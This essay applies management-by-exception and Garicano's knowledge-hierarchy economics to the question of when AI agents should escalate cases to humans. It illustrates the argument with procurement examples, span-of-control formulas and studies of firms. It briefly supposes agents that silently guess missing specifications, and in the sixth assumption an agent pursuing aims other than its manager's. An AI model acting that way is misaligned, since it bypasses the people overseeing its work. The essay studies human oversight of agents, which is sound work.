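# Knowledge hierarchies and management by exception as models of when AI should escalate to humans

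## Management by exception and the question it raises for AI

Under management by exception, the lower levels of an organization handle routine cases and pass only unusual ones to a superior. Managers have practiced it for more than a century, and economists have modeled it mathematically since at least 1972. Experts have little time, so an organization gains by reserving that time for problems that nobody further down can solve. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, now work in a similar way. They do most of the work and bring some cases to a human. Which cases they should bring is an open question, and economists' models of the firm offer one way to approach it.

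Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe a procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase. Suppose one agent finds that its instructions leave out a specification, such as the longest delivery time the manager will accept. The agent can search old orders for the answer, but this takes time and may turn up nothing, and each failed search makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. It can ask the manager, who is busy and has other agents waiting. It can postpone the question and work on parts of the job that don't depend on it, such as extracting suppliers' prices and calculating what the goods will cost on arrival. Or it can pick a plausible delivery time and place the order. Wang and colleagues exclude guessing from their model, but a real purchasing agent can do it, and a correct guess takes less time than searching, asking or waiting.

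The agent cannot decide whether to ask the manager by looking only at its own purchase. A question does little harm if she is idle, but it may do more harm than a late delivery if three other agents have questions that only she can answer. A junior buyer in a purchasing department faces much the same problem, and firms have had a long time to work on it.

### From Taylor to Sloan

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who timed factory work with a stopwatch, gave the idea an early name, the "exception principle". *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1903) describes the manager of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports. He thinks he should initial each one, and that doing so keeps him in touch with the business. Taylor wanted him to receive only condensed reports, and only after an assistant had marked every departure from past averages or from the standards, the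 especially good ones as well as the bad. The manager could then see how things stood in a few minutes and spend the rest of his day on broad policy and on studying the character of the important men under him.

Taylor's exceptions were entries in a report, picked out by someone other than the workman or the manager. Nobody on the shop floor had to recognize when a problem was beyond his ability, and Taylor didn't want much judgment exercised there. He moved as much of the "brain work" as he could into a planning department, and he believed that no gang boss was fit to direct his men until he had learned to obey instructions promptly, even when convinced that he knew a much better way.

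Taylor knew that saving the manager's time takes other people's time. *Shop Management* counts "non-producers", a group that ran from general officers through clerks and foremen to messenger boys. Three very successful companies, one each in France, Germany and the United States, had one non-producer for every six or seven men who worked with their hands. A notoriously badly managed company in the same line of business had one for about every eleven. Four companies prove little, but Taylor added that a firm with a simple, uniform product could manage with fewer non-producers, a qualification that later theory would make precise.

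By 1924 Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, was describing his own job this way. He wrote that routine details never reached him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) quotes the remark as an anecdote and also cites more systematic studies of firms. Sloan's wording fits a somewhat different picture from Taylor's, one in which the cases themselves move up the organization and most of them stop before they reach the top.

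Economists later gave the idea a mathematical form. In 1972, Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner modeled it within team theory, the study of people who share one goal but observe different things (Garicano and Prat, 2011, *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*). Each member acts alone on what he or she has seen until one of them sees something abnormal. They then call an emergency meeting and pool all their observations. The meeting has a fixed cost, so the problem is to work out which observations justify one. No case is exceptional in itself, because the boundary depends on what a meeting costs. Team theory does not explain that cost and the modeler has to assume it, which Garicano and Prat regard as the theory's main weakness.

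In Garicano's model of a knowledge hierarchy, published in 2000, an expert who helps somebody else uses up time. The model matters most where firms depend on tacit knowledge, which nobody can write down as rules, so the only way to learn who can solve a problem is to have them try. If experts could write down everything they know, a firm could get by with a good manual and very few experts. But an experienced buyer may sense that a supplier's quote is too good to be true without being able to explain why. Training every junior to that buyer's level would cost a great deal. It is cheaper to teach most people the common cases and let them ask about the rest. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, think the economist Harold Demsetz put this best: "Direction substitutes for education."

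### Workers, solvers and exceptions

In a knowledge hierarchy, each layer of an organization tries to solve a problem and passes it up if it cannot. Workers meet problems first, and solvers help with those the workers cannot solve. Escalation, which economists also call referral, means passing a case, or a question about it, to a higher layer. A solver's span is the number of workers they can support. Span depends on how often workers escalate and how long each escalation takes, so a manager can support far fewer agents if each asks ten questions a day than if each asks one question of the same length.

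In this vocabulary, an exception is a case that the layer facing it cannot settle correctly with its own knowledge. A purchasing agent that fills in the wrong delivery time and places the order has therefore met an exception, even if it detected nothing unusual.

Ide and Talamàs model an economy in which either party can be a human or an AI. When the AI knows about as much as a human worker, it takes over routine work, and the most knowledgeable people start supporting it. When it knows as much as a human solver, the least knowledgeable people go to it for help. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant relative to human time, so the human is the bottleneck wherever the two work together. This assumption fits the procurement manager well enough, since she can start another agent in a minute but has only so many hours in a day.

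In her case the AI agent is the worker and she is the solver, because she knows how long she is willing to wait. She can be the solver even if the agent is cleverer and better informed in general, including about freight rates and customs duties.

### Acting, asking and handing over

An AI that is unsure about a case can do one of three things. It can act on its own judgment, in this case by choosing a delivery time and ordering. It can ask the manager for one fact and then make the decision itself. Or it can hand the decision over by sending her the quotes and letting her pick the supplier. Searching the records or thinking for longer first may change which option is best, but the agent still has to take one of them.

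Answering an agent's question and taking over its case require different work from a manager, though the two may look alike to her because both arrive as a notification. When she answers a question, the result still depends on what the agent does with the answer. If it has misunderstood the purchase, it may use her "six weeks" to place a bad order. A handover guards against that, but it takes much more of her time because she has to understand the case before she can decide it. Whatever the agent knew and she does not is also lost unless the agent passes it on.

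Computer scientists were working on both options long before today's agents existed. Wang and colleagues recount that Eric Horvitz argued in 1999 for using decision theory to decide when software should act and when it should engage its user. In 2002, Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe modeled how an agent could transfer control to a person and later revise that transfer, since it did not know when the person would respond.

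A more capable agent will have fewer doubts, because it will read the old orders more thoroughly and compare suppliers more shrewdly. But it may still not know how long the manager will wait, or how much extra she would pay to avoid a supplier who once let her down. If she never recorded these preferences, the agent has to infer them from her past decisions or ask her. Uncertainty about what she wants gives the agent a reason to ask, because her answer could change what it ought to do. The same reasoning underlies the off-switch game, a model of when a machine does better by letting a person stop it (see "Different aims and decisions reserved for humans"). The agent still shouldn't ask every time it is unsure, because some doubts are too small to be worth her attention.

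Builders of agents already write rules for when to escalate. Under one rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates if the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. The first condition covers cases where the agent lacks knowledge and may get the case wrong where somebody else would get it right. The other two cover cases where the agent lacks permission, however sure it is. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), for example, a procurement agent with a $45,000 order for a verified supplier must get the supply chain manager's approval because the order is irreversible and exceeds a $10,000 limit.

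Somebody still has to choose the rule's confidence threshold. Raising it makes the agent guess less but interrupt its manager more. A sensible choice depends on what the manager would otherwise do with her time.

### One person and many agents

A poorly chosen threshold is a nuisance when one person works with one agent, but a more serious problem when that person runs several, as a growing number of people do. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating programming and other office work. Weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who delegated at least one job that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the same period.

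All six authors have ties to OpenAI, and the people they describe are early adopters. Among people who used ChatGPT or Codex over a four-week period, fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with organizational accounts and nearly everyone at OpenAI. So the typical office does not work this way yet, though some offices do.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which two Codex agents are working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is programming a checkout and asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped work. The person can answer either question quickly after remembering what each agent was doing. But the answer to a programming question like the second is sometimes already in the project's tests or issue history.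 If the agent finds it there, the person has more attention left for the time zone question.

Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel "mentally fried" from trying to supervise several fast-moving streams of AI work at once. Wang and colleagues mention two organizations that have started to ration human attention. OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, uses customer-service agents with escalation thresholds that it can adjust when staffing is tight. Anthropic employees have developed tools to triage competing requests from their agents. OpenTable's adjustment follows the logic of Marschak and Radner's emergency meeting, since fewer cases justify human help when it is scarcer.

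*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues more generally that one supervisor cannot review every decision of a fleet of continuously running agents, so oversight becomes a problem of allocating scarce attention, with escalation as a main mechanism. Yet descriptions of agents often leave that mechanism vague. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 artifacts on AI agents and found that 7 described escalation clearly, 43 described it partially, and in 13 it was unclear or visibly absent. Limits on an agent's authority were clear in 17. Readers could often tell that a limit existed but not when it applied.

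The same paper argues that a handoff is meaningful only if one knows what triggers it, who receives it, what evidence that person gets and whether the agent stops in the meantime. If the agent escalates after an irreversible order, the manager can help deal with the consequences but can no longer prevent them. If she sees only the agent's own summary, she may miss whatever the agent missed. Economists who study knowledge hierarchies have the most to offer on the trigger, the point at which a worker should stop trying and ask.

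## Garicano's model of a knowledge hierarchy

A worker should stop trying to solve a problem and ask someone else when learning the answer would cost more than asking. The economist Luis Garicano built a model around this comparison in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). The model is easiest to understand if we start with a worker who has nobody to ask.

### A worker alone

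In each period the worker meets one problem. He produces one unit of output if he knows the solution and nothing if he doesn't. Garicano orders all possible problems along a line from most to least common and gives each a position z. The density f(z) measures how common the problems around z are. Learning costs c per unit of length, so learning every solution from 0 to z costs cz. If F(z) is the share of problems in that range, the worker's expected net output is F(z) − cz.

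A worker on his own should keep learning as long as the problems at the edge of his knowledge come up often enough to cover the cost of learning to solve them. He should therefore stop where f(z), the frequency of those problems, equals c, the cost of learning. For example, a buyer working alone would learn how to deal with a late invoice, which turns up every week. She wouldn't study the rules on importing live animals, because orders for them are so rare, even though she would lose such an order if one came in.

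The order of problems on the line depends on how long they take to learn as well as how often they occur. A problem that takes twice as long to learn as an equally common one takes up twice as much of the line, so its density is half as high. A fairly common problem can therefore be far along the line if it takes a long time to learn.

### Workers who can ask

Now suppose workers can escalate problems to a solver. Each escalation takes h units of the solver's time, where one unit is the period in which a worker meets one problem. If a purchase takes a worker an hour and a question about it takes the solver 12 minutes, h is 0.2. Garicano assumes that an escalation takes up only the solver's time, and that it takes just as long when the solver doesn't know the answer, since solvers have to hear a question to know whether they can answer it. He also assumes h is less than 1, so helping with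 a problem takes less time than working on it.

Because the knowledge is tacit, a stuck worker has to ask one person after another until someone has the answer, or until another attempt is too unlikely to succeed to be worth the time. If workers knew whom to ask, they would go straight to the right specialist, as people with faulty wiring call an electrician, and the organization would not need layers.

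A worker who has learned everything up to z₀ asks with probability 1 − F(z₀), and so uses h(1 − F(z₀)) of a solver's time. One solver can support this many workers:

s = 1 / [h(1 − F(z₀))]

Better-trained workers cost more, but each takes up less of the solver's time, so the solver can support more of them.

Garicano proved that the best organization under these assumptions has four features. People specialize in either producing or helping, and only one layer produces. The layers' knowledge does not overlap. Production workers learn to solve the most common problems, and each layer above them learns to solve rarer ones. The organization is a pyramid, with each layer smaller than the one below.

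Common problems belong at the bottom of the hierarchy because fewer questions then have to be passed up. Suppose a purchasing department's buyers know the rules for importing chemicals, which matter in two orders out of a hundred, and their solver knows how to handle late invoices, which matter in ten. Each subject takes a day to learn. If the buyers learned about invoices instead and the solver learned about chemicals, everyone would spend as long learning and the department could solve the same problems, but the solver would get eight fewer questions per hundred orders. The same swap improves any organization in which a lower layer knows how to solve rarer problems than the layer it asks.

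If the layers' knowledge did not overlap, managers would be ignorant of their juniors' work, and few real managers are. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) use a two-layer version of the model in which managers know everything that workers know and more. The predictions about who decides what and about span of control go in the same direction in both versions.

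### How often workers should escalate

To get numbers from the model, we need to assume how quickly problems become rarer along the line. A convenient choice is the exponential density f(z) = λe^(−λz), which means a worker who has learned everything up to z meets an unfamiliar problem with probability e^(−λz). λ measures how predictable the work is. When it is high, a few common problems make up most of the work. The results depend on λ only through the ratio λ/c, which is the return on learning the most common problem. We can assume a ratio of 10, so that learning this problem brings in ten times what it costs.

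A worker on his own stops learning when he still cannot solve a fraction c/λ, or 10%, of his problems. He produces 0.90 units of output per period and spends the equivalent of 0.23 on learning, which leaves him with 0.67.

If the worker can ask for help, a problem he can't solve no longer loses a whole unit of output. The loss is only the time and training of the people who deal with it, which we can call U. He now stops learning where λe^(−λz)U = c. With h = 0.2, U is 0.23. Because each problem he can't solve now loses less than a quarter as much, he leaves 43% of problems to others, more than four times the share he left unsolved when he couldn't ask.

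Solvers follow the same rule, but they use their knowledge more often. In the time a worker meets one problem, a solver handles 1/h problems, which is five here. Learning is therefore worth five times as much to a solver, so he keeps learning until the share of problems he cannot solve is a fifth of the worker's, or 8.6%. Each layer needs only 8.6% as many people as the one below it, so the span s is about 11.6. In general, solvers pass up 1/s of the problems that reach them, and production workers pass up 1/(hs) of theirs.

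One more condition fixes the span itself. People in the model are all alike until they learn something, so an hour of their time must be worth the same in either role. A production worker contributes 1 − (c/λ)(1 + ln(hs)) after costs, and a solver contributes (c/λ)(s − 1 − ln s). Setting these equal gives

s = λ/c − ln h

provided that there is no limit on the number of layers.

With λ/c = 10 and h = 0.2, an organization of 1,000 people would have about 914 production workers, 79 solvers to answer their questions and 7 people above those. Out of every 100 problems, 43 would go up one layer and fewer than 4 would go any further. Net output would be 0.82 units per person, against 0.67 for people working alone. The same formulas show what happens when questions take half as long, or when knowledge pays twice as well:

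| λ/c | h | Span | Problems escalated by production workers | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 11.6 | 43% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 81% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 21.6 | 23% | 0.88 |

Halving h, the time solvers spend on each question, nearly doubles the share of problems that workers escalate. The span barely changes because solvers get almost twice as many questions. If h fell below about 0.08, production workers would do best to learn nothing and ask about everything. Doubling λ/c roughly halves the share they escalate and nearly doubles the span. Since λ/c doubles when work becomes twice as predictable, this result makes precise Taylor's remark that a firm with a simple, uniform product needs fewer non-producers.

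### Cheaper questions and cheaper knowledge

Communication and learning are substitutes. In Bloom and colleagues' two-layer version of the model, a worker should learn to solve a problem if its frequency multiplied by the cost of one escalation exceeds the cost of learning it. Each escalation costs h times what the solver costs the firm in wages and training. Workers should therefore learn less and escalate more when h falls, but do the opposite when the cost of learning falls.

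Bloom and colleagues illustrate the difference with ambassadors and nurses. A century ago, an ambassador could decide on matters of war and peace because consulting the government at home was difficult. Once consultation became easy, ministers made the decisions and ambassadors lost most of their power. Nurses gained power over the same period because easy access to medical information lets them diagnose and treat many complaints that used to require a doctor.

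For an AI agent, h is the time a person needs to read its question, remember what the job was about and answer. Shorter questions, attached evidence and software that lets the person reply with one click all lower h. The model implies that agents should ask much more often when h falls. A company might buy such software so that each employee can supervise twice as many agents. If the agents then asked as often as they should, employees would stay about as busy as before and could not supervise that many, but the company would gain from better decisions.

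Cheaper knowledge means anything that helps an agent find the answer itself, such as a more capable model, searchable records of old orders or a page listing the manager's preferences. These should reduce escalations and let one person support more agents. In the table, net output rises to 0.88 both when workers escalate 81% of their problems and when they escalate 23%, so a company can't tell from its escalation rate alone whether its agents have become more useful.

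Garicano's model fits AI imperfectly because learning costs work differently for software. In the model, each worker bears his own learning costs. A developer trains an AI model once, and every copy then knows the same things, so general knowledge costs very little per agent. If λ/c were 100 and h stayed at 0.2, workers would escalate less than 5% of problems. Those problems would mostly concern a particular manager or company, since each deployment has to learn about those separately.

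The two-layer rule also allows a solver's time to be worth more than a worker's, whereas the exponential example values an hour of each equally. When the worker is an AI and the solver is a human, the human's hour is usually worth far more. The more expensive the solver, the rarer a problem has to be before the worker should leave it to the solver.

### Tests on human firms

If the theory is right, technologies that make knowledge easier to acquire should move decisions down a firm, and technologies that make communication easier should move them up. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 plants belonging to 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned the plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The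 managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' performance.

The researchers combined these answers with a commercial database of the firms' technology. They used enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems as the measure of easier access to knowledge, because these put a company's orders, stocks, deliveries and finances into one database that a plant manager can consult. They used intranets, the private data lines between a company's sites, as the measure of easier communication. The test depends on this classification, and ERP could plausibly help with communication too. But in a separate survey, IT managers at German and Polish firms agreed much more readily that ERP gave managers better information than that it carried instructions faster.

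With both technologies in the same regression, ERP was associated with an increase of 0.19 standard deviations in plant managers' autonomy, and intranets with a decrease of the same size. The opposite signs are the most persuasive part of the study. Both technologies should have increased autonomy if they mattered mainly because they helped units coordinate, or reduced it if they mattered mainly because they let headquarters monitor the plants.

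The evidence on production workers is more limited. The measure of easier access to knowledge for them was computer-aided design and manufacturing software, which helps people on the shop floor solve technical problems. Workers at firms with this software were about 10 percentage points more likely to set their own pace and divide up their own tasks, and plant managers had about 28% more people reporting directly to them. Both results fit the theory, but few firms had the software. Intranets were associated with less autonomy for workers, though the association was not statistically significant. They had no clear association with the number of people reporting to plant managers, on which the theory makes no firm prediction.

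Firms choose their technology, so something else might explain both the technology and who makes the decisions. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for causes of adoption that had nothing to do with a firm's organization. One was distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, began. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and ERP adoption as predicted by distance was again associated with greater autonomy. But that analysis covers only 161 firms, and the estimated effect is almost ten times the original one, which is hard to believe. A similar analysis based on national differences in the price of data lines found that intranets centralize decisions, though with less statistical certainty. The researchers themselves wanted stronger instruments. The simple correlations, which have opposite signs for ERP and intranets, are better evidence than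 these attempts to establish causation.

Espinosa and Stanton (2022), in *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, provide firmer causal evidence, at least on what happens when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. A Colombian government agency randomly assigned frontline employees to a training program. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership, 526 of the study's 655 participants worked on the front line. Trained workers produced more and asked their managers for help less often, and the managers used the time they saved for strategic work. Managers most closely connected to trained employees gained the most. Using a structural model of the hierarchy, Espinosa and Stanton estimate that about 45% of the program's benefits came through managers.

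An earlier version of the study, *Worker Skills and Organizational Spillovers*, used email data to track where workers sent their questions. Trained workers sent fewer emails to their bosses, and bosses became more productive as the emails declined. Some of the more senior trained workers also began to help untrained colleagues, forming an informal layer in the hierarchy between the juniors and the managers.

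The theory also predicts that when a growing firm adds a layer at the top, everyone below can know less, because they can leave rare problems to the new manager. Without a new layer, the firm can grow only if its people know more. Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, tested this with records covering about 90% of the value added in French manufacturing from 2002 to 2007. They sorted employees by occupation into up to four layers, with clerks and blue-collar workers at the bottom, then supervisors, senior staff, and finally owners and directors who drew a wage. They used wages as a measure of knowledge.

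Average wages in a firm's existing layers fell by about 12% relative to trend when it added a layer, and rose by about as much when it dropped one. Firms that grew without adding a layer paid more at every level. One firm that went from two layers to three hired about seven production workers and four second-layer managers, and put another manager above them. Its average wages fell by roughly 6% in the bottom layer and 17% in the second. Averages fell because firms generally promoted or let go of the best-paid people in a layer and hired less experienced people at lower pay, while those who stayed earned about the same as before.

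Caliendo and colleagues found that when firms added a layer, the lower part of the firm's overall wage distribution fell. Merely renaming the best-paid worker a supervisor would not produce this result, because it would lower the average wage of the remaining workers but leave the overall distribution unchanged. They stress that their results are not causal. They looked for the patterns the theory predicts and found most of them.

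Firms were shaped like pyramids less often than the theory implies. Among firms with two layers, 85.6% had at least as many hours of work in the lower layer as in the upper one. The same pattern held between every pair of adjacent layers in only 63.4% of firms with three layers and 56.5% of those with four. When a firm added a layer, hours in most cases grew proportionally more in the lower of its existing layers, whereas the theory implies they should grow more in the higher ones. Caliendo and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the difficulty of hiring knowledgeable people quickly.

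Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe a few smaller studies that support the same conclusion. In American law firms, lawyers in offices with more associates per partner earned more than others of the same rank. After a Colombian bank introduced computerized credit scores, its managers spent more of their time on the hardest lending decisions, a clear example of management by exception.

Together these studies make it fairly likely that firms economize on expert time roughly as the model describes, and the training experiment shows that people ask fewer questions when knowledge is easier to acquire. The studies give much less support for any particular number, such as an escalation rate of 43%, and they can't show that every assumption in the model holds. An assumption may be accurate enough for the model to make correct predictions about a factory but still be badly wrong for an AI agent.

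### Six assumptions to check

Anyone who wants to apply the model to AI has to check at least the following assumptions.

1. Those above can solve what those below cannot. Solvers in the model pick up where workers leave off, so an escalation has a good chance of success. A human and an AI may differ in more complicated ways. Some of an AI's failures will be easy for a person to fix, but others will defeat the person as well. Ide and Talamàs, who added AI to this kind of model, have to specify how its knowledge compares with people's (see "Which AI failures a human can fix").

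2. All problems are worth the same. Every solved problem yields one unit of output, so only frequency and cost decide who should learn it. In a purchasing department, a mistake over printer paper matters much less than the same mistake over a turbine. An agent that followed Garicano's rule literally would settle a common question about the turbine by itself and escalate an unusual one about the paper (see "Deciding whether one case is worth a human's time").

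3. Escalations average out, so there is no queue. The formula for span uses up every minute of the solver's time, yet no worker ever waits for an answer. That works only if questions arrive at a perfectly steady rate. If they arrive at random and the solver has no slack, the queue keeps growing. Alan Beggs later built a model of hierarchies with queues in it (see "Waiting for a busy human").

4. A worker knows when it has failed. Garicano's worker is ignorant about who has the answer, but he always knows that he hasn't got it himself, because nothing comes out. An AI agent can produce a complete and plausible purchase order that is wrong. If it believes the order is right, this is an unrecognized exception, and the agent will not escalate it however cheap it is to ask (see "Noticing that a case is an exception").

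5. The solver's skill and attention do not change. Every question takes the same h, whether it is the solver's first of the day or his fiftieth, and he answers each one equally well. He also keeps what he has learned, even if he never does the routine work. People who see nothing but exceptions may get tired, or lose the feel for an ordinary case that helps them judge an odd one (see "How well people judge when they see only the exceptions").

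6. Everyone wants the same output. Garicano and Prat separate two obstacles that organizations face. People may want different things, and even people who want the same thing have limited time to think and talk. The knowledge hierarchy deals only with the limited time. In firms, workers may exaggerate how hard a problem is and experts may exaggerate how much they know, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report a theoretical result that suitable contracts can overcome both. Bloom and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they took managers' bonuses into account, though they call this a crude test. An AI agent may also pursue something other than what its manager wants, and a bonus is unlikely to help (see "Different aims and decisions reserved for humans").

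## Which AI failures a human can fix

In Garicano's model, problems are ordered along a single line, and a solver can help a stuck worker because she has learned to solve problems further along it. Ide and Talamàs keep that assumption when they add AI. They give each problem a difficulty between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and anyone whose knowledge exceeds a problem's difficulty can solve it. An AI with knowledge z therefore solves a share z of the problems it attempts. In this version, knowledge is fixed from the start and varies from person to person.

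With z in place of F(z₀), Garicano's formula for the span gives the number of agents that one human can support:

n = 1 / [h(1 − z)]

With h = 0.1, the span is 100 agents if the AI solves 90% of problems and 1,000 if it solves 99%. The span grows tenfold because the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%.

The formula counts only how many questions fit into the human's day, so it gives the same span whether she can answer all of them or none. If a procurement manager's 1,000 agents ask her about customs law she has never read, she will spend all day on their questions without being able to help.

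### AI below and AI above

*Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a talk summary, distinguishes "AI below", where one expert directs many AIs, from "AI above", where AI provides expertise to less-trained people who still make the decisions.

The same AI can both escalate problems to people and help people with theirs. In one example from Ide and Talamàs, the AI solves 85% of problems and each escalation takes half a period. Some copies work under people who can solve more than that, some help people who can solve much less, and the rest work without any human. The top experts support AI agents rather than other people because no human worker in the model knows more than the AI. AI agents therefore ask the fewest questions, so each expert can support more of them.

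No firm in the model uses AI in both layers, because a second copy would fail on every problem the first could not solve. Real companies can escalate from a cheap AI to a better one, and Ide and Talamàs show that a weaker AI can remain in use alongside a stronger one if it needs much less computing power. A human above both would see only the problems the better AI could not solve.

An adviser who knows only slightly more than the person asking is of little use to them. If a person who solves 80% of problems asks an AI that solves 82%, the AI can fix two of her 20 failures in every hundred problems. In Ide and Talamàs's model, each problem can be escalated only once. In the version where AI can only give advice, people in this position ask another human instead, even though the AI's advice is free.

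Ide and Talamàs call an AI non-autonomous if it can only give advice, and autonomous if it can also take on problems by itself. A non-autonomous AI has no exceptions of its own to escalate, because a person always does the work and decides when to ask for advice. Most real systems fall between the two. Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, automates much document review and contract analysis but cannot argue a case in court.

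Society produces more in this model when AI is autonomous, because a rule that AI may only advise leaves some computing power idle. But the least knowledgeable people earn more under such a rule, since AI then helps them without competing for their work. The most knowledgeable people earn more when AI is autonomous and they can direct many agents. Policymakers who restrict autonomy would therefore trade output for equality. Ide and Talamàs leave open how much output would be lost for a given gain in equality.

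### What an hour of escalations is worth

Suppose a fresh problem takes an hour and the human can solve a share y of all problems, which is more than the AI's share z. She can fix an AI failure if the problem is too hard for the AI but not for her. The chance that she succeeds, given that the AI has failed, is (y − z)/(1 − z). She gets through 1/h escalations in an hour, so an hour of escalations produces

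(y − z) / [h(1 − z)]

solved problems. Ide and Talamàs derive the same expression as the wage of a person who supports AI agents. Because computing power is abundant relative to human time, some agents always have to work without a human, and each of those produces z. If a firm puts n agents under a human instead, they produce ny between them rather than nz. Competition between firms means that she earns the whole difference.

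Suppose a human can solve 95% of problems, an AI can solve 90%, and h = 0.1. The AI fails on ten of every hundred problems, and the human can solve five of those ten. She can handle ten escalations in an hour, so she solves five problems on average. If she spent that hour on a new problem of her own, she would solve 0.95 problems on average.

Her advantage disappears as the AI improves:

| Problems the AI solves | Agents she can support | Escalations she solves | Problems solved per hour |
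|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 80% | 50 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 94% | 167 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 200 | 0% | 0 |

As the AI improves, her span keeps growing but the value of her help falls, with most of the fall coming at the end. Once the AI solves about 94.5% of problems, she would do better to work on fresh ones, because nearly everything that reaches her is too hard for her as well. An hour of help from someone who could solve every problem would be worth 10 however good the AI became, although the organization would need fewer such people as there were fewer failures to fix.

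The comparison with 0.95 assumes that there are always more problems than people and AI can attempt. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) considers the opposite case, in which computing power is plentiful and problems are scarce. A purchasing department with a fixed number of orders and plenty of agents is in roughly this position. If the manager handles a fresh order, she takes it from an agent that had a 90% chance of getting it right, so her hour adds only 0.05. Escalations are then the better use of her time as long as she can solve anything the AI can't. In Garicano's version, people who know less than an autonomous AI have no work left, and those who know more stay on to handle its exceptions.

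### When people and AI know different things

So far the human has been able to solve everything the AI can solve and a bit more. That may do for a junior and a senior buyer who learned the same trade, but it is a poor description of a person and an AI. An agent may know the customs code of every country it buys from and still not know that the warehouse shuts early on Fridays. In separate work, the same two economists let people and AI be good at different things. Each problem then falls into one of four regions, depending on who can solve it. Suppose a company's purchases are divided up like this:

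| | The human can solve it | The human cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI can solve it** | 50% | 20% |
| **The AI cannot** | 10% | 20% |

The AI solves 70 of every 100 purchases and the human solves 60. She can still fix ten of the AI's 30 failures, because she knows some things it doesn't. If the AI knew everything she knows and more, she couldn't fix any of them.

But she succeeds on only 33% of the purchases that the AI escalates, compared with 60% of purchases in general, because the AI has already dealt with most of the ones she could have handled. A company that tested its manager on a random sample of orders would overestimate how often she could complete the ones its agents escalate.

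We can now work out when escalation pays. If each escalation takes h of the time that a fresh purchase takes, an hour of escalations produces 0.33/h solved purchases, and an hour of fresh ones produces 0.60. Escalation pays only if h is less than 0.33/0.60, or about 56%. For purchases that take an hour each, the manager has to get through an escalation in 33 minutes or less. In general, escalation is the better use of her time if

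H / (H + N) > h(B + H)

where B is the share of cases that both can solve, H the share that only the human can solve, and N the share that neither can. The share that only the AI can solve doesn't appear, because those cases never reach her and she would fail on them if they did. Like the earlier comparison with 0.95, this condition assumes that nobody else would take the fresh purchases. If an agent could take them, she would lose less by answering questions, and longer escalations would be worthwhile.

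The simpler model is the most pessimistic about human help. If a human solves 95% of cases and an AI solves 90%, the human can solve at least five cases in a hundred that the AI can't. The number is exactly five if she fails only where the AI also fails. It rises to ten if they never fail on the same case, and then she can fix everything the AI escalates. Her hour is worth between 5 and 10, depending on how much their failures overlap. A company can't work out the overlap from the two success rates alone, so it has to give people a sample of the AI's failures and see how many they fix.

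The overlap also determines how improving the AI changes the value of escalating. In the example, suppose two new models each solve 80% of purchases instead of 70%, and so get the same score on a test of purchasing. The first model's extra 10% are purchases that neither the old model nor the manager could solve, so she can now fix half of the remaining escalations, and escalating becomes more worthwhile. The second model's extra 10% are purchases that only she could solve, so she can fix none of the remaining escalations and the model should stop asking her.

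### Screening and integration

The AI tries every case first, so the manager in the example sees only the ones it couldn't solve. She then has to solve each of these by herself, using what she already knows. This screening saves her time but doesn't help with the 20% of cases that neither of them can solve.

Some problems that neither the agent nor the human can solve alone may be solvable if they combine their knowledge. Suppose a chemical can enter the country without a special permit in shipments under a certain size. The agent knows this but thinks the factory needs the whole order at once. The manager knows the factory could take the order in two batches but doesn't know about the permit rule. Together, they could work out that splitting the order into two small enough shipments avoids the need for a permit. This integration of knowledge can make escalation worthwhile even when the human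 is slow.

If integration solved half of the cases that neither the manager nor the agent could solve alone, together they would settle 20 of every 30 escalations instead of ten. With twice the success rate, an escalation could take twice as long and still produce as much per hour. It would then be worthwhile even if it took up to 111% as long as a fresh purchase. Integration would probably take longer than screening, since the manager and the agent each have to explain something to the other.

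Whether a company gets screening or combined knowledge depends partly on how its agents escalate. If an agent hands over the case alone, the manager can only screen. If it also sends her what it has found out, or asks her for one fact and finishes the job itself, they can combine what they know.

### What people know that a better AI does not

For most technical questions, the set of cases that only a human can solve is likely to keep shrinking. More capable models are least likely to replace human knowledge that isn't technical, such as what the manager wants, what happened at the factory this morning, or an unwritten rule that everyone in the office follows.

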